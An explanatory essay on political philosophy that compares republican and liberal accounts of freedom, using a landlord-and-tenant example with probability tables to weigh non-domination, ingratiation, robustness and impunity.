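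Herington agrees that anyone choosing between the two lives in advance should prefer Carol's, but he is asking how good each life was in retrospect. Bao might have wanted to be free of the risk, but if she had known everything, including that the defect would never harm her, she would have had little reason to care about it. The defect also didn't stop her from making reasonable plans, because people plan based on what they believe.

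This reasoning does not transfer easily to domination. Herington uses natural risks because he accepts that imposing a risk on someone may wrong her even if the risk never harms her. A republican can therefore agree with him about Bao and still say that a hidden master wrongs his slave.

Laborde thinks that a slave who is happily unaware of being a slave is still unfree, but that one who knows it is less free. Knowledge can make a slave's life worse. She compares the slave's uncertainty to that of a lodger who could be evicted at any time, and so makes no friends nearby and keeps looking for somewhere else to live. But it seems odd to say that telling a slave the truth takes away some of his freedom, since he may need the truth to escape.

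Suppose a woman grows up believing that she is free, although in law she is her guardian's slave and he has never told her. If he would use his legal power to stop her from leaving home, Carter and Kramer must agree with Pettit that she is unfree to leave, because on both views a person can be unfree without knowing it. But if he would let her go and would never use that power, she is free to leave on Carter and Kramer's liberal account, while Pettit still says that she has a master.

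## Why a lower probability of interference need not mean more freedom

In *Freedom and probability*, Pettit argues that making interference with someone less likely does not always make them freer. Liberals accept that people cannot free themselves by giving up the desires that others would frustrate. Pettit argues that, by the same reasoning, people cannot free themselves by charming whoever has power over them. If he is right about both, each strategy can lower the probability of interference without adding to anyone's freedom.

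Pettit's argument concerns A, who chooses between two options, x and y, and B, who can interfere. In this example, A is Agnes, a tenant farmer who plants either wheat (x) or hemp (y) each spring, and B is Bertram, her landlord. The law lets Bertram plough up a tenant's crop whenever he likes. He never objects to wheat, so whether he interferes depends on what Agnes plants and how he feels about hemp.

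| | Bertram would let hemp stand | Bertram would plough up hemp |
|---|---|---|
| **Agnes plants wheat** | No interference | No interference |
| **Agnes plants hemp** | No interference | Interference |

Bertram interferes in only one of the four cases, and philosophers disagree about how much of the table matters to Agnes's freedom. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that a man is free if nothing hinders him from doing what he wants and is able to do. On that view, Agnes is free in any year when she wants to plant wheat, even if Bertram would have ploughed up hemp. Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century liberal who made the term "negative liberty" famous, held a stricter view, on which Agnes is free to choose her crop only if Bertram would let either one stand. Pettit thinks Agnes is free only if Bertram is unable to plough up her crop at will, because he could otherwise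 change his mind about hemp tomorrow.

### Becoming free by wanting less

Berlin at first described freedom as the absence of obstacles to what a person wants to do, but he later withdrew this description. He came to think that a person's freedom depends, in the metaphor that Carter borrows from him, on how many doors are open. Applied to Agnes, his argument against the earlier view runs as follows:

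1. Suppose that Agnes is free in her choice of crop if nobody interferes with the crop she wants to plant.
2. Bertram would plough up hemp but not wheat.
3. Agnes can therefore become free by losing her wish to plant hemp.
4. But nobody becomes free merely by ceasing to want what others would prevent.
5. So Agnes is free in her choice only if nobody would interfere with either crop, whichever she wants.

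The fourth step is hard to deny, because a prisoner who has grown too fond of his cell to want to leave is still locked in. The Stoics said a wise man could be free in chains, but Berlin thought they were describing a retreat from the world rather than the kind of freedom a jailer takes away.

The same argument works against anyone who measures freedom by the overall probability of interference. Suppose Agnes plants wheat with probability 0.9 and hemp with probability 0.1, and Bertram is certain to plough up only the hemp. The probability that he interferes in a given year is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. After a few ruined harvests, Agnes loses interest in hemp and plants wheat with probability 0.99. The probability of interference falls to 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, but Bertram would still be certain to plough up hemp if she planted it. If a lower probability of interference meant more freedom, a government could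 make its subjects freer by teaching them to want only what it allowed.

### Becoming free by pleasing the powerful

Agnes could also go on wanting to grow hemp and try to win Bertram over. She could laugh at his jokes, ask his advice about drains, and bring him a goose every spring. Pettit's argument about this strategy follows Berlin's step by step, but starts from the view that Berlin ended with:

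1. Suppose that Agnes is free in her choice of crop if Bertram, in his present frame of mind, would let either crop stand.
2. Bertram would plough up hemp, but Agnes can win his goodwill, and he would then let it stand.
3. Agnes can therefore become free by ingratiating herself with Bertram.
4. But nobody becomes free merely by ingratiating themselves with someone who has power over them.
5. So Agnes is free in her choice only if Bertram lacks the power to interfere at will, whatever his frame of mind.

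Ingratiation is a harder problem for liberals than adaptation because it can change the conditional probability too. Suppose Agnes ingratiates herself so well that Bertram would plough up her hemp only 5 times in 100. If she still plants it one year in ten, the overall chance of interference is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The conditional probability would be the same if a reform took away landlords' right to touch their tenants' crops, and Bertram disliked hemp as much as ever but would break the law only 5 times in 100.

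| Situation | Chance that Agnes plants hemp | Chance that Bertram ploughs it up if she does | Overall chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Agnes loses interest in hemp | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Agnes charms Bertram | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| The law changes | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

Interference is equally probable whether Agnes charms Bertram or the law changes. Pettit thinks only the change in the law makes her freer, because only that change ends her need for Bertram's goodwill.

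Pettit does not object to every attempt to please. In *Domination and Subordination*, he points out that a person may have good reason to defer to someone simply to win their affection or patronage. A man who laughs at his neighbour's jokes because he hopes to marry her need not be under her power. Agnes's case is different because she laughs at Bertram's jokes to save her crop.

### Control without interference

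Pettit argues that Bertram can take away some of Agnes's freedom even if he lets her plant what she likes, because he can control what she does without interfering, by watching and being ready to step in. Pettit calls this "invigilation", the usual word for supervising an examination. An invigilator may sit in silence for three hours, but the candidates go on writing undisturbed only because the invigilator has seen nothing to object to. Similarly, Bertram leaves Agnes's field alone when she plants wheat, but he would have stepped in if she had planted hemp. She plants wheat because she wants to and because he allows it, so in Pettit's terms she acts by his leave.

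While Bertram still objects to hemp, liberals can accept most of this, because Carter and Kramer also count his readiness to step in as prevention. The idea of invigilation fits less well once Agnes has won him over. He is then hardly ever ready to stop her from planting anything, though he could become ready if his feelings changed. If he has also moved abroad and seldom thinks about his tenants, it is odd to say he is watching over them. But Pettit's case does not depend on whether Bertram is watching. In Pettit's 2026 account, one agent can dominate another because of a feature that "need not be reflected in anything they actually do or communicate". Bertram has to know that he can interfere, but he need not want to or pay Agnes any attention.

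### Where Pettit lets probability count

Because Pettit insists on what Bertram *could* do, the philosopher Niko Kolodny charges him with being a possibilist, someone who treats every possible interference alike, however improbable. Pettit answers by distinguishing what is possible *for* an existing agent from the mere possibility *that* some agent will come to have power.

Bertram can plough up Agnes's hemp because he already has the legal right and the plough. Agnes's cousin Clara owns her farm, so nobody else has such a right over her crops, but parliament may one day pass a bill giving it to the local magistrate. Clara might then have a master, and Pettit thinks this should worry her only in proportion to its probability. A 3 per cent chance of the bill passing gives her a small reason to worry, and a 60 per cent chance gives her a large one.

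Agnes has more reason to worry the likelier Bertram is to turn against her. But Pettit thinks she also has grounds to complain that she is already in Bertram's power, however unlikely Bertram is to use it. Pettit calls the first concern "probability-based" and the second "power-based".

This position, bounded probabilism, holds that probability determines how seriously to take the danger that someone will acquire power over a person, but not whether that person is free once someone has it. A republican government can therefore follow much of Goodin and Jackson's advice. If it can guard against only one new kind of master, it should choose the kind most likely to appear. But it can't treat Agnes as free just because Bertram, who still has power over her, has become less likely to use it.

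Pettit draws the boundary where he does because he thinks we should treat people as choosers, not as objects of prediction, when we judge freedom. A statistician with records of Agnes's fields might put the chance of wheat next year at 90 per cent, but that figure is of no use to Agnes when she is deciding what to plant. Hemp is as much an option for her as wheat, even though she seldom chooses it. Pettit applies the same reasoning to Bertram. We may be able to predict that he will leave the hemp alone, but he can still choose to plough it up. On Pettit's view, the fact that this choice is unlikely is no reason to discount it, just as it is no reason to discount Agnes's choice of hemp.

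Liberals accept this reasoning about Agnes but not about Bertram. Carter holds that an agent's freedom depends on other people's wills but not on her own. This difference is justified because, to find out whether Agnes is free to grow hemp, we ask what would happen if she tried. We suppose that she tries, however unlikely that is, and leave the rest of the world as it is, including Bertram's feelings about hemp. Predicting what other people will do is not disrespectful either. Pedestrians do it whenever they step onto a crossing and expect the drivers to stop.

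A republican can reply that Bertram's will differs from other facts about Agnes's surroundings, such as the weather. She can ask Bertram for permission and resent him if he refuses, but she can't do either with hail that might destroy her crop. This difference may well give her a complaint against Bertram that she could not have against the weather. But it does not follow that her complaint is about losing any *freedom* beyond the freedom to do what Bertram would actually prevent. Pettit needs a further reason to think so, and the ingratiation argument is supposed to provide it.

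### The liberal reply

The adaptation argument does not undermine Carter and Kramer's account of freedom. On their account, what matters is how likely Bertram would be to block each course of action if Agnes attempted it. For hemp, that probability is 1 both before and after she loses interest in it. In his 2008 chapter, Carter grants that republicans may be right that some liberals have overlooked the ways domination restricts freedom. But he thinks those liberals misunderstood what their own definition implied, and that republicans have adopted the same misunderstanding.

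Adaptation can change the conditional probability indirectly. A guard who notices that a prisoner no longer wants to leave may stop locking the door. On the liberal account, the prisoner is then freer because the door is unlocked, not because he is content. He would have gained just as much freedom if he had only pretended to be content.

Liberals have a different reply to the ingratiation argument. Carter and Shnayderman point out that if a person avoids interference only by currying favour, stopping would lead to a reduction, "perhaps indeed a very great reduction", in what she could do afterwards. Their account measures her freedom by the options she can exercise together, so a need to flatter reduces it.

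Suppose that each spring Agnes decides whether to plant wheat or hemp and whether to bring Bertram a goose. He never ploughs up wheat. He ploughs up hemp 5 times in 100 if she brings the goose, and always if she doesn't. Her four courses of action, weighted equally, then give an expected preclusion of 0 + 0 + 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, and her freedom score is 1 − 1.05 ÷ 4, or about 0.74. If Bertram did not care about geese and always ploughed up hemp, her score would be 1 − 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. A landowner who would lose hemp only 5 times in 100, with or without a goose, would score 1 − 0.1 ÷ 4 = 0.975.

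On these figures, Agnes is freer than she would be under a landlord whom nobody could win over, which seems right, because she has a way of growing hemp. But she is less free than the landowner, who can grow it without pleasing anyone. Her score for that spring is 0.74 whether or not she brings the goose, because it already includes all four courses. The liberal can therefore agree with Pettit that she does not free herself by bringing it.

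The goose works like the price of an airline ticket. Carter observes that a person with just enough money for a ticket is free to pay and board the plane, but not to board and keep the money. A person who buys the ticket is using that freedom, and someone who could board without paying would have more of it. Similarly, Agnes is free to grow hemp and please Bertram, but not to grow hemp and ignore him. This is true even if Bertram never asks for the goose, because on Carter's account a threat only reveals a readiness to interfere that already restricts her.

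### Goodwill that lasts without further effort

This reply works as long as Agnes has to keep pleasing Bertram. Suppose instead that after she has given him geese for ten years, he becomes permanently fond of her. He would now let her hemp stand 95 times in 100 even if she never brought him another goose or spoke civilly to him again. Her score is now 0.975, the same as the landowner's. The liberal has to say that she has become freer by ingratiating herself.

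The liberal can reasonably hold that ingratiation can make a person freer, though Pettit would call this absurd. A prisoner who talks a guard into unlocking his cell becomes free to walk out. He has changed what will happen if he tries the door, whereas learning to love his cell would have changed only his desires. Ingratiation is therefore less like adaptation than Pettit's parallel suggests.

Pettit can answer that the guard could lock the door again whenever he liked. But that makes the prisoner unfree only if a door does not count as open while someone else can close it at will, which is what the ingratiation argument was supposed to prove. The argument may still help people notice that they already believe this, but it gives others little reason to believe it.

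The clearest remaining disagreement is about goodwill that the weaker party gives up nothing to get or keep. Bertram has another tenant, Alan, who reminds him of his dead brother. Bertram would let Alan's hemp stand 95 times in 100 however rude Alan was to him, and Alan has done nothing to earn this. Alan has not given up any desires, and he does not have to avoid doing anything for fear of offending Bertram. He is as free in his choice of crop as the landowner on the liberal account, if his risks in later years are no higher than hers, but he is unfree on Pettit's account, because he still needs Bertram's permission to plant.

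Carter and Shnayderman report that liberals, besides calling such cases unrealistic, reply that if interference really were so unlikely, there would be no reason to describe Alan's life as precarious or fearful, and so no reason to call him unfree. Carter and Shnayderman also quote Kramer's remark that the best way to make the use of oppressive powers less likely is usually to prevent the accumulation of such powers. Liberals therefore have good reason to support the law that takes away Bertram's right, even if they think it would hardly change Alan's freedom while Bertram's affection lasts.

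A republican might argue from Agnes's case to Alan's. Both now have a landlord with the same power and the same lasting affection for them. If Agnes is still unfree, Alan must be unfree too, since it should not matter how Bertram came to like him. But a liberal can argue in the opposite direction. Alan is free because Bertram is no more likely to stop him than anyone is to stop the landowner, so Agnes is now free too. On this view, the bad part of her situation was the ten years she had to spend pleasing Bertram. Much of the ingratiation argument's appeal comes from how demeaning those years were, and Alan never went through them.

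Alan's case is harder for Pettit because of Pettit's own test of when people have enough protection. They should be able to look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to others because of those others' power to interfere. Alan has little to fear from Bertram and would gain nothing by deferring to him. Pettit could reply that Bertram's affection may fade, and that Alan has reason to be polite in case it does. But the strength of that reason depends on how likely the affection is to fade and how likely politeness is to help if it does. If both probabilities are close to zero, Pettit can still say that Alan is unfree, but only by appealing to the power-based complaint itself.

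## What it means for non-interference to be robust

Alan's hemp is exactly as safe as the landowner's. Bertram leaves the landowner's hemp alone because the law would punish him for touching it, and he leaves Alan's alone because he is fond of Alan. Because of this difference, republicans say that the landowner enjoys non-interference robustly and Alan does not.

Something is robust if it holds both as things are and across a range of ways they might have been. The word means little until someone specifies the range, since a tent that keeps out any amount of rain may still blow over in a light wind. Republicans who say that Alan's freedom from interference is not robust therefore have to specify which features of his world they vary and which they hold fixed.

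Pettit argues that freedom requires interference to be absent in scenarios that vary in what we want to do "and, crucially, in what others want us to do". The passage is from his 2012 book *On the People's Terms* and is quoted in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (Bryan, 2021). *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (Moen, 2024) puts this more formally, using an idea from the philosopher Christian List. A "socially possible world" is one particular combination of the preferences of everyone in a society. A definition of freedom is minimally robust if it requires non-interference only in the actual world, and maximally robust if it requires non-interference in every socially possible world. Moen suggests that Pettit's view falls somewhere between the two but cannot say exactly where, because Pettit has called the amount of dependence on others that freedom allows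 "a matter of judgement or stipulation".

### What may vary and what stays fixed

Alan's case could vary in what he tries to plant, what Bertram wants, what Bertram can do, and who else is around.

| What is different | Example | Weight for Carter and Kramer | Weight for Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alan tries to do | He plants hemp, though he nearly always plants wheat | Full, however unlikely | Full, however unlikely |
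| What Bertram wants | His affection for Alan turns to spite | In proportion to its probability | Full, however unlikely |
| What Bertram is able to do | A new law lets him seize tenants' livestock too | In proportion to its probability | In proportion to its probability |
| Who else is around | A magistrate arrives with power over everyone's crops | In proportion to its probability | In proportion to its probability |

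The two sides give different weights only when Bertram's wishes change. They also use the probabilities in the last two rows differently. Carter and Kramer include them in the measure of Alan's overall freedom, while Pettit treats them as the risk that Alan will come under some further power. But most of the dispute about robustness concerns changes in the wishes of someone who already has power.

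On Pettit's view, Alan is free in his choice of crop only if Bertram would not interfere whichever crop Alan planted and however Bertram felt about it, given the actual laws, resources and people. Taken literally, this condition would make the landowner unfree too. The law protects her by threatening Bertram with a fine, which deters only people who mind paying it. If Bertram did not care about fines, prison or disgrace, he would plough up her hemp as well. The condition therefore has to hold Bertram's ordinary dislike of punishment fixed while letting his feelings about hemp and his neighbours vary.

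Pettit seems to accept this. In *Domination and Subordination*, he says that the prospect of being "slighted or ostracized" may be enough to keep richer people from using certain powers. That prospect would deter only those who care what others think of them. Moen also quotes Pettit's earlier claim that what makes a person unfree is someone else's "power of relatively costless interference". Bertram can plough up Alan's hemp without penalty, but he would be fined for ploughing up the landowner's.

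Other people's wishes have to stay fixed too. The landowner relies on a constable who would come if she called. In some socially possible worlds, the constable dislikes her as much as Bertram does and helps him plough. If her freedom required non-interference under every combination of wishes, she would have none, and several critics argue that republican freedom is unattainable for reasons of this kind. Bryan excludes worlds with different human psychology or laws of nature, or with a sudden revolution in political culture. He calls the robustness requirement "a rough device" for picking out improbable threats within existing social arrangements.

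As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett have proposed a more precise limit. They say that we can ignore the possibility of a hostile Bertram if nobody would act differently after everyone learned that he is not hostile. Suppose a bank refuses to lend to Alan because Bertram, his landlord, could destroy his hemp. If everyone learned that Bertram would never touch Alan's hemp, the bank would lend, so the possibility of a hostile Bertram matters and Alan is unfree. But if everyone learned that Bertram would never touch the landowner's hemp, nobody would act differently, because nobody was worried about it.

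Critics of this proposal reply that it still depends on probability, since people disregard a danger when they think it unlikely enough. This seems right about the landowner. The bank lends to her because the law makes an attack on her crop improbable, and if such attacks became common, it would stop lending regardless of the law.

### Close worlds that are very unlikely

Philosophers often call a possible world close or remote depending on how much would have to change for it to be actual. An improbable world can be very close. A lottery ticket has almost no chance of winning, but only a few numbered balls would have to fall differently for it to win.

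The same is true of many things that people could do to one another. Nadia drives a colleague home every evening, and he could easily grab the steering wheel and send the car into a ditch. Nothing stops him except that he doesn't want to, and he almost certainly never will. Carter and Shnayderman use the example of a man whose wife could stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. They point out that the worlds in which she does so are all very close to the actual world, however improbable they are.

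Moen describes a way of measuring closeness that makes the difference clear. A world in which one person interferes with another is close if the first would be likely to succeed in interfering *if he tried*. The probability that he interferes also depends on how likely he is to try:

chance of interference = chance that he tries × chance that he succeeds if he tries

Suppose that on any evening there is one chance in ten million that Nadia's colleague will try to grab the wheel, and that he would succeed nine times in ten if he tried. Oscar's former business partner tries every night to break into his email and delete his messages, but he guesses the password only one night in a thousand.

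| | Chance that he tries | Chance that he succeeds if he tries | Chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia's colleague | 0.0000001 | 0.9 | 0.00000009 |
| Oscar's former partner | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Interference with Oscar is about 11,000 times as likely as interference with Nadia, but it is much further away on this measure. His former partner would need to make an extraordinary guess, while Nadia's colleague would only need to reach out his hand. Like the colleague, a benevolent master is very unlikely to try to stop his slave but almost certain to succeed if he tries. Carter and Kramer find little unfreedom in the cases of the colleague and the master because they look at the chance of interference, whereas someone who looks only at the chance of success finds a great deal.

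That second verdict is hard to accept about Nadia, and Pettit does not have to accept it. Her colleague could not grab the wheel with impunity, because the police would arrest him, whereas nobody would arrest the master. But this shows that republicans must have more in mind than how easy it is to interfere. Most laws against violence do little to make violence harder. They work mainly by making people less willing to attempt it, and kindness does the same. For Pettit, the law differs from kindness because it still penalizes interference when a person stops being kind.

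### Freedom as independence

Closeness matters most to a view that drops the condition about impunity. List and Valentini (2016), in *Freedom as independence*, defend a conception of freedom that lies between the liberal and republican ones. They arrive at it by asking whether freedom requires the absence of constraint to be robust or merely actual, and whether every constraint imposed by other people counts against freedom or only arbitrary or unjustified ones. Combining the answers gives four possible conceptions.

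| | Every such constraint counts | Only arbitrary or unjustified constraint counts |
|---|---|---|
| **Absence need not be robust** | Liberal non-interference | Moralised non-interference |
| **Absence must be robust** | Freedom as independence | Republican non-domination |

*Understanding Freedom as Independence* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, explains that Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin held versions of moralised non-interference, the view that justly locking up a burglar does not reduce his freedom. Freedom as independence, which almost nobody had defended before List and Valentini, implies that an imprisoned burglar is unfree even if his sentence is fair, and that a slave is unfree even if his master never interferes.

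Pettit would object to his place in the table, since he denies that "arbitrary" is a moral term. List and Valentini think it becomes one when he applies it to government. Almost any tax goes against someone's declared interests. According to Philosophical Disquisitions, they argue that Pettit can call such a tax non-arbitrary only by deciding that some interests are morally legitimate and others are not.

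The liberal entry is also open to dispute. Carter and Shnayderman call the description of liberal freedom as the absence of "actual interference" potentially misleading because it suggests that liberals consider only what happens in the actual world. They acknowledge, however, that List and Valentini qualify the description.

List and Valentini know that liberals can appeal to probability, but they use the example of the benevolent master to argue that this is not enough. They judge definitions of freedom by two tests, which Moen quotes. A definition should treat actual or possible constraints as sources of unfreedom if they "stand in need of justification", and it should fit reasonably well with how people ordinarily talk.

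List and Valentini ask whether a slave is free to take a nap. His master is less likely to stop him when the master is in an easygoing mood, when he approves of naps, or when the slave has managed to please him. But List and Valentini think that even then it would be misleading to say the slave is genuinely free to nap, in the way a person with no master is. The master's power also needs justifying, however unlikely he is to use it. So the slave is unfree by both tests, and a liberal who judges freedom by the probability of interference gives the wrong answer.

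Part of this argument is no objection to liberals, because they already hold that a slave is less free if he has to please his master or if the master's good mood may pass. The argument is an objection to their view only if the chance of interference is low whatever the slave does, and stays low.

The appeal to ordinary language is less conclusive in the slave's case. Moen points out that List and Valentini do not address a conflicting intuition, that people are free to do the things they actually do. If the slave napped from two o'clock until three and nobody disturbed him, it is odd to insist that he was not free to do so. Most people would probably agree both that he was free to take the nap and that he was not a free man. The second statement may be about his standing in society rather than his freedom to do particular things.

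The other test is also less decisive than it looks. The master certainly owes his slave a justification, but people can owe one for things that do not reduce anyone's freedom, such as insulting a friend or breaking a promise to write. Carter and Shnayderman add that pedestrians may fairly ask why their town has no barriers at crossings to protect them from drivers. The town has a good answer, since accidents are rare and barriers are expensive. But if a possible constraint makes people unfree whenever someone may ask for it to be justified, pedestrians are unfree to cross the road, however safe the crossing is.

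List and Valentini suggest a way to soften these verdicts. Freedom as independence could come in degrees, so that a person has more of it the more possible worlds there are in which nobody interferes with them. A slave whose master can stop him in only a few situations would then be freer than one whose master can stop him in nearly all of them.

To use this version, we would need to know how to count possible worlds, a difficulty that Carter and Shnayderman mention but set aside. Suppose we sort a master's possible moods into ten kinds, and he would lock the gate in three of them. The slave's freedom to go out is then 7/10. If we divide each of the three bad moods in two, by whether the master is annoyed about his breakfast or the weather, he locks the gate in six moods out of thirteen. The slave's freedom falls to 7/13, or about 0.54, though nothing in the household has changed.

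Weighting each mood by its probability would solve this problem. If the master is in a bad mood one day in a thousand, the slave's freedom to go out is 0.999 however we divide the bad moods. But this is the liberal measure that List and Valentini set out to replace. They could instead grade freedom by how hard it would be for the master to lock the gate if he wanted to, which doesn't depend on how often he is in a bad mood. That would measure the master's power, and a liberal would ask why it also measures the slave's freedom.

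Carter and Shnayderman press this question with an example from List and Valentini, the Patriot Act, which expanded the United States government's powers to investigate terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. They compare its effects on Joe, a white, middle-class Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa, a devout young Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The government is far more likely to use these powers against Musa. On the liberal account, the Act therefore takes away much more of Musa's freedom than Joe's, but Carter and Shnayderman argue that List and Valentini have to say it affects both men equally.

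List and Valentini could answer that Joe and Musa share a complaint about the government's power, and that Musa has a further complaint about how the government is likely to use it. This is a sensible view of the Act, but it makes probability matter to Musa in its own right and leaves open whether Joe's complaint is about his freedom.

### Powers that exist and powers that might

Pettit's distinction between what is possible *for* an existing agent and the possibility *that* such an agent will appear is meant to keep republicans from having to count every possible constraint. It also gives him a reply to a further objection from Niko Kolodny. Kolodny thinks the main thing wrong with being a slave or a servant is ranking as someone's inferior. He considers this a better complaint than domination because it concerns "what happens right here, in the actual world", whereas republicans complain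 that the master behaves badly in some other possible world.

Pettit replies that domination is a fact about the actual world too. Imagining what Bertram would do if he turned hostile reveals to Alan "an actual feature" of Bertram, his power. Alan's power-based complaint is about this feature, not the chance that Bertram will turn hostile. As Pettit notes, Kolodny himself grants that having power over someone depends partly on what one *can* do to them.

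Pettit is right about this. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard. Its fragility is a fact about how the glass is now, although we describe it by saying what would happen if someone dropped it. Bertram's power over Alan likewise consists of things that exist now, such as a law, a plough, and courts that would take Bertram's side.

It is harder to explain why a change in Bertram's will should be so different from other changes that interference would require. Pettit holds that people have the power to interfere only if they know they have the means. Suppose Bertram has never heard of the law about tenants' crops and would not dare touch the crops without its backing. On Pettit's account, he does not yet dominate Alan, and Alan should worry about Bertram finding out only to the extent that it is likely. Once Bertram reads a letter from his lawyer explaining the law,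 he dominates Alan, no matter how fond of Alan he is.

Before the letter, Bertram would plough up the hemp only if he learned about the law and turned against Alan. Each of these might have one chance in a thousand. For Pettit, it counts in Alan's favour that Bertram is unlikely to learn about the law, but not that he is unlikely to turn against Alan. Pettit can defend this by saying that a man who doesn't know the combination of a safe cannot open it at will, while a man who knows it and doesn't want the money can. That fits how we ordinarily talk about powers, but it doesn't explain why Alan's freedom should depend on Bertram's powers rather than on everything that affects how likely Bertram is to act.

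### Whether liberals must care about an unused power

The probability that Bertram will interfere also depends on facts about the actual world, such as his fondness for Alan. Liberals consider all the facts about Bertram and ask what he would do if Alan planted hemp, while republicans leave out his goodwill and ask what he could do. Both ask about situations that may never arise, and base their answers on facts about the actual world. So Pettit has a good reply to Kolodny, who accused republicans of disregarding the actual world, but that reply gives liberals no new reason to count Bertram's power as a loss of freedom.

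Harrison Frye, whom Bryan quotes, concludes instead that republicans should stop defining freedom by interference in other possible worlds and look for what in our own world makes us independent of other people's wills, such as laws and institutions that make their wishes irrelevant to our decisions. Bryan agrees that institutions are important but keeps the possible worlds as a "litmus test". If a small change in someone's mood would ruin another person, the institutions that should protect that person are probably missing something. Liberals can use the same test, since a missing protection often makes interference more likely.

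Liberals also have to care about an unused power when other people react to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a kind husband in a society that lets husbands frustrate their wives' choices. He is extremely unlikely to stand in his wife's way, but his power over her may affect whether employers offer her a job. Similarly, if the bank refuses to lend to Alan because his landlord, Bertram, could destroy the crop, Alan can't buy a plough, and the shopkeeper would stop him from taking one without paying. Carter's measure counts this as a loss of freedom, so Alan is less free than the landowner even though Bertram would never harm him. The exception is if the bank knows how fond Bertram is of Alan, since it would then not have this reason to refuse the loan.

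None of these reactions occur in an example from the philosopher Gerald Gaus, which Bryan discusses at length. During the 1990s, a former Soviet general in Ukraine keeps control of a battery of nuclear missiles. He maintains them as a hobby and has no inclination to fire them. Nobody else knows about him, so nobody fears him, flatters him, or turns down a loan because of him. At the end of the decade, he gives the missiles up. Gaus accepts that he was a little less secure than he had thought, but finds it counterintuitive that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

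Pettit's distinction doesn't exclude this case. The general exists, has the missiles, and knows that he could use them, so he has actual power over everyone within range. Some republicans avoid this result by saying that one person can dominate another only within an existing social relationship, in which each takes account of what the other may do. Bryan rejects this limit because people can depend on someone's restraint without knowing that the person exists. He accepts that the general made the people within range less free, and thinks the case is evidence of a failure to regulate weapons and enforce international law.

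A liberal can want the same regulations, because they would make a nuclear attack less likely. Gaus and Bryan disagree only about whether the general's power itself made people less free, apart from the tiny risk that he would use it. Pettit's point that such a power is actual cannot settle this, since Gaus never denied that the missiles existed.

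## Whether robustness makes everyone unfree

Gaus's general would make people unfree only because he happens to have missiles. Several critics go further and argue that by the republican standard nobody could ever be free. A relative could attack us in our sleep, our neighbours could join forces against us, or an army could seize the government. If freedom requires protection against all of these, however unlikely, no society can make its members free. The objection matters because republicans want governments to promote republican freedom. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, admit that there is no point in advocating an ideal that is "inescapably frustrated".

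### A wife with a kitchen knife

List and Valentini argue that a slave is not free to take a nap. Carter and Shnayderman reproduce the passage but replace the slave with Mark, the husband whose wife could stab him as he falls asleep, and the master with his wife. By the same reasoning, Mark is not free to nap even if his wife is in a good mood, since his nap depends on her choosing not to kill him. Death would also prevent everything else he might do, so he is not free to do anything. He is therefore as unfree as a man whose wife is about to stab him.

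On Carter and Kramer's account, Mark is slightly less free than he would be if nobody could get a knife, other things being equal, and much freer than the man whose wife is about to stab him.

Pettit can say that Mark's wife, like Nadia's colleague in the car, could not interfere with impunity. Carter and Shnayderman reply that Pettit does not say exactly what impunity means. They take him to mean that a person has impunity only if there is no possibility of punishment. On that reading Mark's wife lacks impunity, but so does a slave owner who runs a one-in-a-million risk that a reforming judge will convict him, and Pettit would surely not say that this risk frees the slaves. If impunity instead means that no punishment actually follows, there is always a possible world in which Mark's wife interferes and goes unpunished, so Mark is unfree again. As Moen reports, other critics add that criminals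 often escape punishment and law enforcement depends on the motives of officials and on people's willingness to report crimes.

A third, more sensible reading is that a person has impunity if punishment is too unlikely to reassure the potential victim. According to Moen, this is roughly Pettit's view in *On the People's Terms*, where a free person has "no good reason to be anxious" about interference. Pettit admits that the requirement is vague and thinks we can judge how probable punishment has to be only by intuition, case by case. On this reading Mark is free, but only because his wife would probably go to prison if she stabbed him.

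Republicans therefore care about probability here, but not the same probability as liberals. Lovett and Pettit explain that protecting one person against another always means making interference less probable whatever the other person wants. Suppose Mark's wife wants to kill him on one night in 100,000, and the threat of prison stops her on all but one in 1,000 of those nights. If the law allowed wives to kill their husbands, she would go ahead on half of them. Republicans compare one in 1,000 with one in two, ignoring how seldom she wants to kill him. Liberals take that into account, so they compare a nightly risk of one in 100 million with one in 200,000.

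Carter and Shnayderman also find it odd that the prospect of punishment should stop the danger of a stabbing from counting against the victim's freedom, since a stabbing takes that freedom away whether or not the killer goes to prison. Pettit can answer that punishment matters because it deters. But on that view, a punishment that deterred nobody would leave Mark unfree, however reliably the courts imposed it.

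List and Valentini cannot appeal to impunity, because it was part of the requirement that interference be arbitrary, which they dropped. They could instead limit their concern to *permitted* interference, since the law permits the master to stop his slave but does not permit Mark's wife to stab Mark. Carter and Shnayderman argue that this would contradict List and Valentini's own test, under which a constraint counts if it needs justifying, whether or not the law permits it.

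Requiring robustness would also make people unfree in new ways. Mark may lawfully use the bathroom, but his wife may lawfully get there first. He may nap in the afternoon, but his neighbour may mow the lawn and keep him awake. Others may lawfully get in the way of most things that the law permits people to do. List and Valentini could avoid these results by giving little weight to improbable interference or by bringing back impunity, but they would then be liberals or republicans.

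### Neighbours who could join forces

The threat of prison may deter one attacker, but it does less to deter a crowd large enough to overpower the police. Dowding (2011), in *Republican freedom, rights, and the coalition problem*, argues that for any person, in any part of life, some set of other people could always dominate her if they combined. Pettit answers that only actual coalitions dominate people, not potential ones. Dowding objects that this makes domination depend on people's dispositions and what they expect of one another, so we cannot define it by institutions alone.

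Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that Pettit cannot dismiss potential coalitions, because Pettit's own account of democracy relies on one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is unfree if others have the power to interfere with her and only their own goodwill or conscience holds them back.
2. People who could interfere with her by acting together have such a power, even if none of them has it alone and none of them wants to use it.
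3. Everyone who lives in society lives among people who could do this.
4. Only other people could protect her from them, and those people could join forces against her too.
5. So everyone who lives in society is unfree.

The conclusion applies to kings and generals as well. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest man can kill the strongest "by confederacy with others".

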